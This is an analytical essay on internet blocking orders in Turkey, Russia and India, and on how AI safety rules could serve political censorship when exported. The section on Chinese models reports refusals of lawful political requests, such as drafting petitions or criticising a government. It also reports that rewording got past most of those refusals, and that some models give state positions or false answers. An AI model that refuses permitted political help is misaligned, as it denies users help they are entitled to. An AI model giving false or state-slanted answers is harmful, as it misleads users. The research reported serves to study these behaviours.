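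The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against members of the Council of Europe, and its judgments bind them. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that restricts expression has to show that the restriction is "prescribed by law", pursues a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. To meet the first condition, a statute must allow people to foresee how officials will use it and must protect them from arbitrary decisions.

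Ahmet Yıldırım published his academic work on a website built with Google Sites. In June 2009 a court in the Turkish city of Denizli blocked another person's Google site after prosecutors accused its owner of insulting the memory of Atatürk. The next day the telecommunications directorate told the court that it could block that site only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the court agreed. Yıldırım asked the court to block only the other person's site instead. The court refused, relying on the directorate's recommendation.

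Under Law 5651, a block ended automatically if prosecutors dropped the case. As far as Yıldırım knew, they had dropped this one in March 2011 because they could not identify the owner, but in April 2012 he still could not open his own site.

The European Court unanimously found a violation of Article 10. Turkish law allowed judges to block publications suspected of an offence, but nobody suspected Yıldırım's site or Google Sites itself. The law did not authorise blocking a whole domain or require judges to look for a narrower method. The directorate could also get a block widened without bringing a case against the affected sites. The Court awarded Yıldırım €7,500 in damages and €1,000 in costs. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque wanted the judgment to add that Turkey had a duty to amend the law, but the majority did not include this.

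Turkey changed the law in 2015, but the new Article 8/A gave whole-site blocks the kind of legal basis that the Court had found missing, without an effective check on their use. A ruling that the law doesn't authorise a block is therefore weak protection against a government with a majority in parliament, which can change the law. The Court's other requirement, that judges weigh the harm to lawful sites, is harder to remove through legislation, but it only works if judges apply it.

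### The Russian judgments of June 2020

In December 2012, weeks after Russia's blocking register opened, readers told Vladimir Kharitonov that their internet providers had blocked his news site about electronic publishing. An American company hosted the site at the same network address as *The Rastaman Tales*, a collection of cannabis-themed folk stories that the drug control service had listed in the register. A Moscow court upheld the block as a lawful measure to protect children from information about drugs, without considering the effect on Kharitonov's site. The Constitutional Court refused to review the law and blamed the hosting company.

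In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian law did not require Roskomnadzor to check whether other sites used an IP address before blocking it, although common internet tools would have shown this quickly. Roskomnadzor also did not have to warn the owners of those sites or show them the decision. No court or independent body had approved the block.

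Kharitonov was one of many site owners affected. A Slovak research group, the European Information Society Institute, told the Court that Russia had blocked about 6.5 million internet resources by June 2017, 97% of them only because they shared an IP address with a targeted site. The group also said the owner of a blocked site could abuse the system by switching it to any other site's IP address, which would make that other site unavailable in Russia too.

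The Russian government defended itself partly by citing British, French, German, Chinese and American laws against child pornography as evidence that every state filters the internet. In this way, a government can easily use the strongest case for blocking to defend a much weaker one. According to Kharitonov, the tales that started the case had been sold in Russia as a printed book for years.

The second case, the European Court of Human Rights' *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020), concerned Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and Yezhednevny Zhurnal, the opposition sites that Roskomnadzor blocked in March 2014. Prosecutors had complained of a "uniform thematic trend" in the sites' coverage of unlawful protests. Roskomnadzor's notices instead cited calls for extremist activities, and they named whole sites rather than specific pages, so the owners did not know what to delete. Kasparov.ru guessed that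 one picture was the problem, replaced it and asked for access to be restored, but received no answer. The government later said that the site had still contained banned material.

The judges found that the prosecutors had identified no call to attend a protest on the first and third sites, which had reported on the trials of earlier demonstrators. They called the prosecutors' interpretation "arbitrary and manifestly unreasonable". They also held that blocking the sites as a whole served no legitimate aim, a conclusion the Court rarely reaches. Russian law did not require officials to warn the owners, involve them in the decision, or explain why the block was too urgent to wait for a judge.

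The Court decided two more Russian cases on the same day, according to Voorhoof's *ECtHR* (2020). In one, a website stayed blocked after its owner deleted the banned e-book that prompted the block. In the other, officials made Grigoriy Engels remove a page about tools for getting around internet filters, because readers could use the tools to reach extremist material. The judges compared this to restricting printers and photocopiers because people can use them to copy such material.

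Russia did not change its approach. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body that supervises judgments, deplored a reported deterioration in access to information. When the company behind Yezhednevny Zhurnal opened a new website, the authorities blocked it as a copy of the old one. The Court found another violation in January 2023, but Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights*, noted that the Court's judgments had "minimal impact" on Russian practice. By then the Council of Europe had expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. At least three years after the expulsion, it was still urging Russia by letter to carry out the judgments against it.

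### What Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled

Turkey's Constitutional Court has struck down several blocking powers. The table is based on *The Authority to Block Access in Türkiye*, a chapter of the latest annual report by the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD).

| Power | Annulled | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 of Law 5651, on content that violates personal rights | 11 October 2023, with effect from 10 October 2024 | Applicants turned to Article 8/A and the civil courts |
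| The Religious Affairs Presidency's powers over Qur'an translations and editions | 7 December 2023 | Parliament re-enacted them in Law 7549 of May 2025 |
| The football federation's power to block pirated broadcasts | 17 June 2025, with effect from 14 July 2026 | No re-enactment reported |

The powers that parliament re-enacted therefore concern religious publications. Under the new text, a judicial authority orders removal when the Presidency applies for it, and an objection does not suspend the order.

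Law 7578, the child-protection law of April 2026, did not restore Article 9. *Türkiye’s amends Internet Law with new framework for digital game platforms*, a summary by the international law firm CMS, lists no such clause. According to the summary, large social networks must now answer every user complaint made under the internet law within 48 hours. That deadline previously applied only to complaints about content covered by Article 9 or by Article 9/A, which protects private life. A minister who feels insulted can use this route, though the platform only has to reply and can reject the complaint.

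The annulment of Article 9 did little to stop people from getting news removed, because they turned to Article 8/A. News items blocked under that article rose from 127 in 2024 to 2,118 in 2025, according to İFÖD's *About the Freedom of Expression Association and the 2025 EngelliWeb Report*. Some of the increase came from the crackdown after İmamoğlu's arrest, so the annulment does not explain all of it. Civil courts also began issuing blocks as preliminary injunctions.

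In a case brought by the media company Artı Media, the Constitutional Court had already identified "structural problems" in Article 8/A and said the article needed redrafting. In 2026 Parliament instead shortened the deadline for obeying Article 8/A orders. The court decided no individual complaints about Law 5651 during 2025, and the complaints about the 2024 blocks on Wattpad, Roblox and the chat service Discord were still pending.

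Lower courts also ignore rulings that the Constitutional Court does make. In one group of cases, *Abdullah Kaya and Others*, it found 503 violations, each of which required a judge to reopen the original decision. In about 57% of them, or roughly 287, the judge never did, so a person could win in the Constitutional Court and still find the article blocked.

On paper, Article 8/A has a better safeguard than Russian law, because the regulator's order lapses automatically if a judge doesn't rule on it within 48 hours. But this doesn't help if judges approve every order, and İFÖD found that most of the decisions in 2025 gave no real reasons. A judge who spent the full 48 hours on an order like the one against 146 X accounts would have less than 20 minutes per account.

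### India's ruling on notice to users

Indian courts are more willing to rule against officials, so the main difficulty there is getting a case before a judge. On 21 August 2026, Meta blocked the Facebook page of Haryana 24 News Network in India after the police superintendent of Yamuna Nagar sent Meta a notice under Section 79(3)(b). The network did not receive a copy. According to Mehta's *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'*, the police said that one of the network's directors, who was accused in an extortion case, had used the page to intimidate the victim and witnesses.

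On 5 October, Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya of the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside and ordered Meta to restore the page within 24 hours. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports two main findings.

- **Rank.** Only an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general can issue such a notice, and the superintendent was below it. The state said it had delegated the power to him but could not name a rule that allowed this.
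- **Notice.** The IT Rules don't expressly require officials to tell the user. The judge held that natural justice, the principle that people should be heard before a decision goes against them, makes this a duty anyway. Officials must give the user a copy when they send the notice to the platform.

The judge also rejected the state's argument that the company should have complained to Meta first, because the company had never seen the notice it would have been complaining about.

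The finding on rank could invalidate many notices, including the two that the journalist Sachin Gupta told Singh had come from inspectors. The finding on notice lets users discover such faults, because a user who gets a copy can see who signed it.

But the user receives the copy at the same time as the platform, which has three hours to act. The user will usually learn of the objection as the post disappears, too late to answer it. The ruling binds officials in Punjab, Haryana and Chandigarh, while judges elsewhere may follow it but don't have to. The text of the rules still does not require notice, as Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) pointed out. Because the case concerned Section 79(3)(b), the ruling leaves in place the confidentiality rule for orders under Section 69A.

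Three weeks later, the Kerala High Court had to ask the central and state governments whether either had ordered Meta to block the Facebook page of NoCap, an independent news platform (Jennath, 2026, *Kerala High Court Seeks Centre, State Responses On Blocking Of Digital News*). If there was a notice, a copy of it would have answered the question without a lawsuit.

Other Indian rulings have filled smaller gaps. In a case about the journalist N. Madhavan Kutty, the Kerala High Court held that police could not have an entire account blocked because of a few objectionable posts (Jennath (2026), *'Entire Social Media Account Can't Be Blocked For Few Objectionable Posts'*). Users can also appeal against platforms' decisions to the Grievance Appellate Committee, which the central government set up. The Delhi High Court ruled in October that the committee can't dismiss an appeal merely because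 the platform has failed to supply information (Thapliyal (2026), *GAC Can't Reject Account Suspension Appeals Due to Lack of Information*). These decisions help people who can afford to sue, but few will do so in a system that sends out tens of thousands of web addresses a month.

### Publishing the orders

Where judges don't restrain the government, outsiders can still record what it does. İFÖD scans about 290 million domain names and 46 million news articles from 180 news sites every day to see what has disappeared. It also collects orders from news sites and from Lumen, an American database of removal requests shared by the platforms that receive them. Without this work, the public would not know that Article 8/A orders more than doubled in 2025.

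Publication has rarely got a post restored, however. It is mostly useful as evidence. The European Court, for example, relied on outside counts to conclude that millions of Russian sites were blocked by accident. Russia's official register also helped Kharitonov, who could look up his site's address and learn which agency had caused the block and when, though not why. A record kept abroad is safer, because the police who send removal requests can also target those who publish them, as Delhi Police did in November 2026.

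Platforms hold the best records but publish them unevenly. X forwards some Indian police notices to the affected users. But in Turkey, according to İFÖD, it hid accounts quickly after receiving Article 8/A decisions and did not share those decisions with the account holders. Statistical reports like Meta's cannot replace the orders, since readers can't tell from a total of several million restrictions which officer objected to which post.

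### Narrow blocks and foreign courts

Granting Yıldırım's request to block one address rather than all of Google Sites would have kept every lawful site on the service available. Engineers can build such limits into a blocking system without a judge's involvement, and the limits can protect a very large number of people. If the Slovak group's figures were right, a check for shared addresses could have prevented up to 97% of Russia's blocks.

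Narrow blocks protect bystanders, though, and do little for the people whose content is blocked. Turkey's orders against news items mostly targeted particular articles. Precision may even make political censorship easier, because millions of people notice when a government blocks all of YouTube to remove one video, and some of them object, but hardly anyone notices if it removes only the video. Narrow scope is therefore worth having only if the orders are also published.

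The European Court of Human Rights is slow. It ruled three and a half years after the block in Yıldırım's case, more than six years after the blocks on the three opposition sites, and seven and a half years after Kharitonov's readers lost access. None of the applicants got a remedy while the news on their sites was current. Lawyers elsewhere can still cite the judgments before judges willing to listen, and companies can use them as a reasoned basis for calling an order unlawful. But of the five countries compared here, only Turkey is still subject to the Court. India, Indonesia and Malaysia have no regional human rights court.

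### When companies refuse

A platform can also refuse to comply with an order, as X did when a Turkish court told it to hide Grok's account. Refusal works immediately and doesn't depend on a judge, so it is the strongest of these safeguards for the person whose post is at risk.

If a service refuses to remove content, the government may block the whole service. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 after its operators declined to remove passages about the state's alleged links to militant groups in Syria. Readers in Turkey lost access to every article, in every language, until January 2020. The passages stayed up, but readers regained access only because the Constitutional Court found the block unconstitutional.

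Third parties can suffer as well. In Kharitonov's case, Roskomnadzor asked the American hosting company to remove the cannabis stories and blocked the shared address when it did not. The company had no duty to obey a Russian agency. The block also affected the other sites on that address, although their owners had no say in the company's response and most of them probably didn't know about the request.

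Under Turkey's 2026 law, if a network doesn't pay a fine, Turkish taxpayers may no longer buy new advertisements on it, and its traffic is then slowed. A large company can therefore expect to lose money in Turkey long before its service is blocked. The government also avoids the public anger that a sudden block would cause.

Refusing an order makes most sense when it is plainly political and the company is so popular that blocking it would lose the government support. Turkey blocked Instagram only briefly in 2024, while Wattpad, Roblox and Discord, which have fewer users to complain, stayed blocked indefinitely. For most other orders, it is better for a company to hide the post only in the country concerned, send the user the order and deposit a copy in a database abroad. The post stays hidden there, but its author knows whom to sue. This is also less risky than refusing. X has passed police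 notices on to Indian users and still operates in India.

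## Which AI safety rules carry the same risk when exported

When a platform is ordered to remove a post, it can forward the order to the author, who may then go to court. Many AI safety rules apply while a company is training a model or preparing to release it, before there is a post to restore or an author to notify. Governments are now copying these rules from one another, as they copied Germany's NetzDG. Some could be used for political censorship as easily as a blocking register, while others would be nearly useless for it.

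### A test of five questions

The history of the older tools suggests five questions to ask about a new one.

1. Does the tool work on any content? Hash matching finds a protest photograph as easily as an abuse image.
2. Who defines the banned category? A statute can describe it narrowly, or a ministry can fill in a phrase like "public order" as it goes.
3. Is the list or order secret?
4. How fast must companies comply? A deadline of hours leaves no time to check or appeal.
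5. Can outsiders check how officials use it?

Each answer scores 0 for little risk, 1 for some and 2 for a lot, so the highest total is 10.

The totals are only a rough guide, as the scores of two older tools show. The Internet Watch Foundation's hash list scores 7. Matching works on any image (2), the entries are secret (2) and platforms act on a match at once (2), but inspectors can check the entries (1) and the staff apply a legal definition of child abuse (0). Turkey's Article 8/A scores 9, with the same marks except on the definition, where "public order" scores 2. Nobody has shown political use of the British list, so the definition probably matters more than any other question.

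| Rule and case | Any content? | Who defines it? | Secret? | How fast? | Outside checks? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release (India, March 2024) | 2: whole model | 2: ministry, with "unreliable" undefined | 1: advisory public, decisions need not be | 2: immediate effect | 2: nobody can test an unreleased model | 9 |
| Duties on what a model may say (China, 2023) | 2: any answer | 2: regulator, in vague terms | 2: keyword lists secret | 1: before launch, no deadline in hours | 1: researchers can count refusals but not see instructions | 8 |
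| Power to suspend a service (Vietnam, 2025) | 2: whole service | 2: officials, "when necessary" | 1: users notice, reasons may stay private | 2: no minimum notice | 1: the outage is visible, the evidence may not be | 8 |
| Labels and identifiers (India, 2026) | 2: any realistic AI image or sound | 1: published rules, unclear on satire | 1: labels visible, identity requests not | 1: at upload, but a label removes nothing | 1: anyone can see labels, nobody can count unmaskings | 6 |
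| Incident reporting (Vietnam, 2025) | 1: any AI system, but a report deletes nothing | 2: includes "public order" | 1: penalties published, reports need not be | 1: "urgently" | 1: published inspection findings | 6 |
| Biological and cyber tests (Britain and US, 2024) | 0: a few dangerous skills | 0: specialists, from known hazards | 1: questions secret, results published | 0: no removal | 1: outsiders can read the results but not rerun every test | 2 |

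The scores apply to the versions in the table, and another country's version of the same rule could score quite differently.

### Labels and identifiers in India

India's February 2026 rules, which shortened the removal deadline to three hours, also require companies to mark realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. Services that let people make or share such material have to label it prominently, according to the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026). Where technically feasible, they also have to embed permanent metadata or another marker, such as a unique identifier, and must not let anyone remove it. Large platforms have to ask users whether an upload is AI-made and check the answer. The ministry dropped an earlier plan to require labels covering 10% of the picture.

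A visible label does little harm to a satirist and may even help, because it shows viewers that the scene is fake. The identifier carries more risk. It points to the company's computer system rather than to the user, but it could still lead to the user's name.

1. An anonymous satirist makes a realistic video of a minister with an AI app, and the app embeds an identifier in the file.
2. The police find a copy on X and read the identifier, which shows them which app made it.
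3. If each file has its own identifier, the app's records may link it to an account. If all the app's files share one, the trail ends with the app's name.
4. The police demand the phone number or email address behind the account.

India's synthetic media rules let companies choose between one identifier per file and one per service. *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), a statement by the video-focused human rights group WITNESS, objects that nothing stops the government from making companies link identifiers to accounts. Requiring one identifier per service would remove most of this danger and still tell viewers that a picture came from an AI tool.

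The rules also give complainants a more direct way to identify users. If a user breaks the rules on synthetic media, the platform may disclose their identity to a complainant who claims to be the victim. Disclosure has to follow "applicable law", but WITNESS points out that the platform does not have to warn the user first or meet a clear standard for validating the claim. A politician depicted in a satirical video could file such a complaint. The ministry added this provision after the public consultation on its draft.

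One satirist has already had to choose between getting a hearing and staying anonymous. Prateek Sharma ran @DrNimoYadav, a parody account with about 1.36 million followers. On 18 March 2026 the government ordered X to withhold it and 11 other accounts. The order cited "AI-manipulated content" that questioned the government and defamed the prime minister, according to ThePrint's *HC order to restore ‘Dr Nimo Yadav’ X account* (2026). X told Sharma that it had withheld the account but gave no reasons, and he sued.

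According to the Delhi High Court's judgment in *Prateek Sharma versus Union of India and Ors* (2026), the government asked Sharma on 27 March for an official identity card before it would let its review committee hear him. Three days later X gave the court a redacted copy of the blocking order, and Sharma finally saw it. On 6 April the judge called Sharma's request to get the account back reasonable, subject to verification of his identity. He ordered X to restore the account but kept the disputed posts hidden until the committee decided. Sharma had to appear before the committee in person.

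Sharma's case shows that the government treats AI-made mockery as a threat to public order and asks critics for their names. It doesn't show that the new identifier unmasks satirists, because the government used Section 69A against him instead. Sharma gave his name because he chose to sue, but with an identifier in every file, officials might be able to identify critics who don't.

The Wire (2026) reported that other satirists also work anonymously, including PunsterX, which has more than 2.6 million followers. Rahul P. (2026), a legal researcher in Bengaluru, expects cartoonists who use AI tools to censor themselves once every image is traceable. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet. It is also unclear how much satire the rules cover, since they apply only to material that people are likely to take for real. Nishith Desai Associates considers clear parody probably exempt and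 satire a grey area.

### Approval before release

India briefly went further on 1 March 2024, when the IT ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to report on their compliance within 15 days. The month before, a user had asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini had replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A junior IT minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law. After startups and investors protested, the ministry issued a new advisory on 15 March that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement.

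The ministry never defined "unreliable", and a model's political answer had prompted the advisory. A company could reasonably have concluded that a model that criticised the prime minister would not get permission. The company would probably have trained its model to avoid the subject before applying, so the public would have seen neither an order nor a deleted answer.

There is a case for approving some models before release. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, so a later check may come too late. But that argument supports approval based on written criteria for particular dangers, with published reasons for each refusal, and the 2024 advisory had neither.

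### What Chinese models refuse to say

China requires approval before release and restricts what a model may generate. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines "national unity and social stability". A service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

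*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes the test that companies have to pass. They submit 2,000 questions covering political content, discrimination, intellectual property and other risks. The model must refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them. It may refuse at most 5% of the harmless questions, but companies probably write those themselves. Companies also keep an unpublished library of at least 10,000 banned keywords. By November 2025, 611 services had registered.

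A company therefore cannot pass the safety test without also passing the political one. Regulators can test a model for discrimination without requiring it to avoid discussing the Tiananmen protests, but a country that copied the whole procedure would also adopt the political test.

Researchers can observe some of the results from outside. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

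In the newest study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request has three versions that differ only in the city names and the word for the government. The researchers sent them in English to ten models.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
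|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two open-weight, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government. But they also refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government. Three of the four could distinguish criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify requests, and they labelled mere criticism correctly about 95% of the time. They still refused much of it, so the restriction covers more than what the models classified as able to start a protest. The restriction is also easy to get around. In a separate English test, rewording got help with 74.5% of the requests the models had first refused.

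Neither study can show that regulation caused the refusals, because the models also differ in training data and other choices. Fortune (2026) reported on research in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in a common training dataset and signs that American models had absorbed some of it. The American models in Liu and colleagues' test also refused requests about China more often.

Filters outside the model are harder to explain by training data, because someone has to build them. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 finance questions when accessed through its developer, Moonshot, but answered all 20 through another provider. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with influence campaigns, found that Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before the newer Kimi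 K3 could answer. The regulator's rules are the most likely reason for these filters, though the evidence doesn't include the companies' instructions.

People in countries that never adopted China's law may still be affected by it when they use a Chinese model. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and entities, from cuisine to human rights. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 gave China's official positions instead of describing the country's situation in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. Across all four models, the share on the ten most affected topics was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. CEIAS asked each question once, used an AI model to score the answers and reached the Chinese models through an intermediary service, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

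### What Kazakhstan and Vietnam changed

Two authoritarian states have recently passed general AI laws that borrow from the European Union's AI Act. Kazakhstan's president signed its law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia. The law firm GRATA International says in *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"* that the draft was based partly on the EU act.

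Like the EU, Kazakhstan classifies AI systems by the risk they pose, according to EY (2025). Tengrinews' *ChatGPT under control* reported that the Kazakh law also requires labels on deepfakes, bans emotion analysis, and emphasizes "national values", among other things. The law has 31 articles, according to Unicase's *Kazakhstan’s First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026*, while the EU act has 113. A short law usually leaves more for ministries to settle by order, so its effect on speech will depend largely on those orders.

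Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, is easier to compare. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, Vietnam took many of its concepts from the EU act. The table compares the original EU act with the *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) passed by Vietnam's National Assembly.

| | EU | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation, and exploiting vulnerable people | Banned | Banned |
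| Social scoring | Banned | Not among the banned acts |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions | Not among the banned acts |
| "Fake content" that could endanger national security or social order | No such ban | Banned |
| Labels on deepfakes | Required, lighter for art | Required, lighter for art |
| Serious incidents | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Similar, plus harm to cybersecurity and public order |

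Vietnam kept the bans that mainly restrict companies, left out two that would restrict the state, and added one that restricts speech. The laws copied from NetzDG likewise kept more of its obligations than its limits.

The wider definition of an incident could turn a safety report into a report on political speech. Suppose a chatbot helps villagers write an appeal against the seizure of their land, and a protest follows. Officials could call this an incident that damaged public order. The developer would then have to urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also request a suspension "when necessary". Users have a duty to report incidents too. The same reporting form wouldn't cover this case in the EU, because helping with a lawful protest isn't harm under the EU definition.

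The Vietnamese law has some safeguards. Companies do not have to reveal source code or model parameters when they explain a system to officials, and officials must publish inspection findings and penalties. The law does not clearly require the authorities to publish suspension requests.

Italy used a suspension power with more restraint. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The authority published the order and later a list of the changes needed to lift it, and the service returned on 28 April. The case scores 4. The order affected the whole service and took effect at once, but an independent authority issued it publicly under an existing privacy law. Malaysia's block of Grok came closer to this standard than Indonesia's.

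### Tests for biological and cyber dangers

Tests of dangerous capabilities are the hardest of the six rules to use for censoring speech. In November 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published results from their joint pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined what the model could do in areas including biology and cyberattacks, and how well its safeguards held. The institutes could not order Anthropic to change an answer about politics, and the results did not show how the model answered political questions.

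Biology tests are harder to use for political censorship than cyber tests, because a government can't easily describe a political cartoon as help with a pathogen. "Cyber threat" is a vaguer term, and Russia already bans information about getting around its internet blocks. A Russian version of the cyber test could treat advice on setting up a VPN as a dangerous skill, and a model that passed would help the censor by withholding that advice.

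"Manipulation" is an even looser term. The EU's 2025 code of practice for the largest models lists harmful manipulation among the risks companies should assess, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Persuasion by AI is a serious concern, but if a ministry exported the whole list to Vietnam, officials there could easily apply the manipulation category to opposition campaigns.

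### The dispute over exporting rules

Supporters of exporting AI rules argue that common minimum standards protect people everywhere, since AI models and fakes cross borders. When the EU agreed its AI Act in December 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said it would contribute substantially to global rules. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, open for signature since September 2024, also seeks to set common standards, and it ties AI governance to human rights and democracy. A woman in Hanoi whose face appears in a fake nude needs help as much as one in Paris, and her government may be slower to act without a foreign law to copy.

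Critics reply that this benefit does not require combining rules about dangerous systems with rules about speech. WITNESS accepts India's right to regulate synthetic media but wants filtering before publication limited to categories with established detection, such as known CSAM. Rahul P. similarly argues for rules that focus on high-risk uses. WITNESS also warns that flaws in India's internet rules could spread because other countries look to them as a model.

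Governments that object to conditions set by outsiders appeal to sovereignty. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called on AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they serve, and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. On that view, a foreign company or government that made free speech a condition of its help would be interfering. Vietnam's law also commits the state to protecting its sovereignty in AI while helping to shape global standards.

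The objection is reasonable when exporters would fail their own conditions. The American Take It Down Act gives users no way to contest a removal, and an Indian judge cited that law in defence of Sahyog. But a government's sovereign right to write its own laws does not entitle it to another country's test methods, staff training or access to unreleased models, and a supplier can refuse to provide these for political policing.

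### Conditions for exporting a rule

**Narrow definitions.** An exporter should offer a test or reporting scheme only for a closed list of dangers, and should end its support if the recipient adds "public order" or "national security" as a general ground. Leaked blocklists from Denmark, Australia and Thailand support this condition, because similar tools produced very different lists under different speech laws. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that vague bans spread to speech beyond their target, since the Chinese models refused criticism even though they could distinguish it from mobilisation, but fear of the regulator is only one possible reason.

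A recipient should publish each order, its legal ground and the authority behind it, withholding only material such as the addresses of abuse sites. Sharma got his account back a week after the blocking order reached the court. His lawyer could then offer to delete particular posts, although they stayed hidden. Turkish researchers could count political blocks largely because they could find many of the orders. There is good evidence that publishing orders exposes censorship, but weaker evidence that it prevents it.

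The body that tests models for biological and cyber dangers should have no say over political content. China shows the danger of combining the two, because its companies need one approval for both. Separate lists under a single regulator are not enough, as Russia's registers showed. The agencies need different heads, budgets and legal powers, and ideally a court that can keep them apart. The example of Britain's abuse-image charity supports this separation, though Britain also has stronger courts.

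Each rule should lapse after, say, three years unless parliament publishes how officials have used it and then renews it. There is less evidence for this safeguard than for the others. None of the removal laws compared here ended on a fixed date, and India withdrew its permission requirement after two weeks because companies protested. A government with a loyal majority can also renew any rule. An expiry date on the exporter's own support is more useful, because the recipient's parliament can't extend it.

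Nobody can attach these conditions to the text of a law, which any government can copy. Exporters can attach them to training, software, shared hash lists and test methods, and can later withdraw everything except the knowledge already passed on. That makes biological tests a good first export, followed by visible labels. A government that wants approval powers or control over a model's political answers needs little outside help to write the rule, so an exporter's useful choice is to refuse to help run it.
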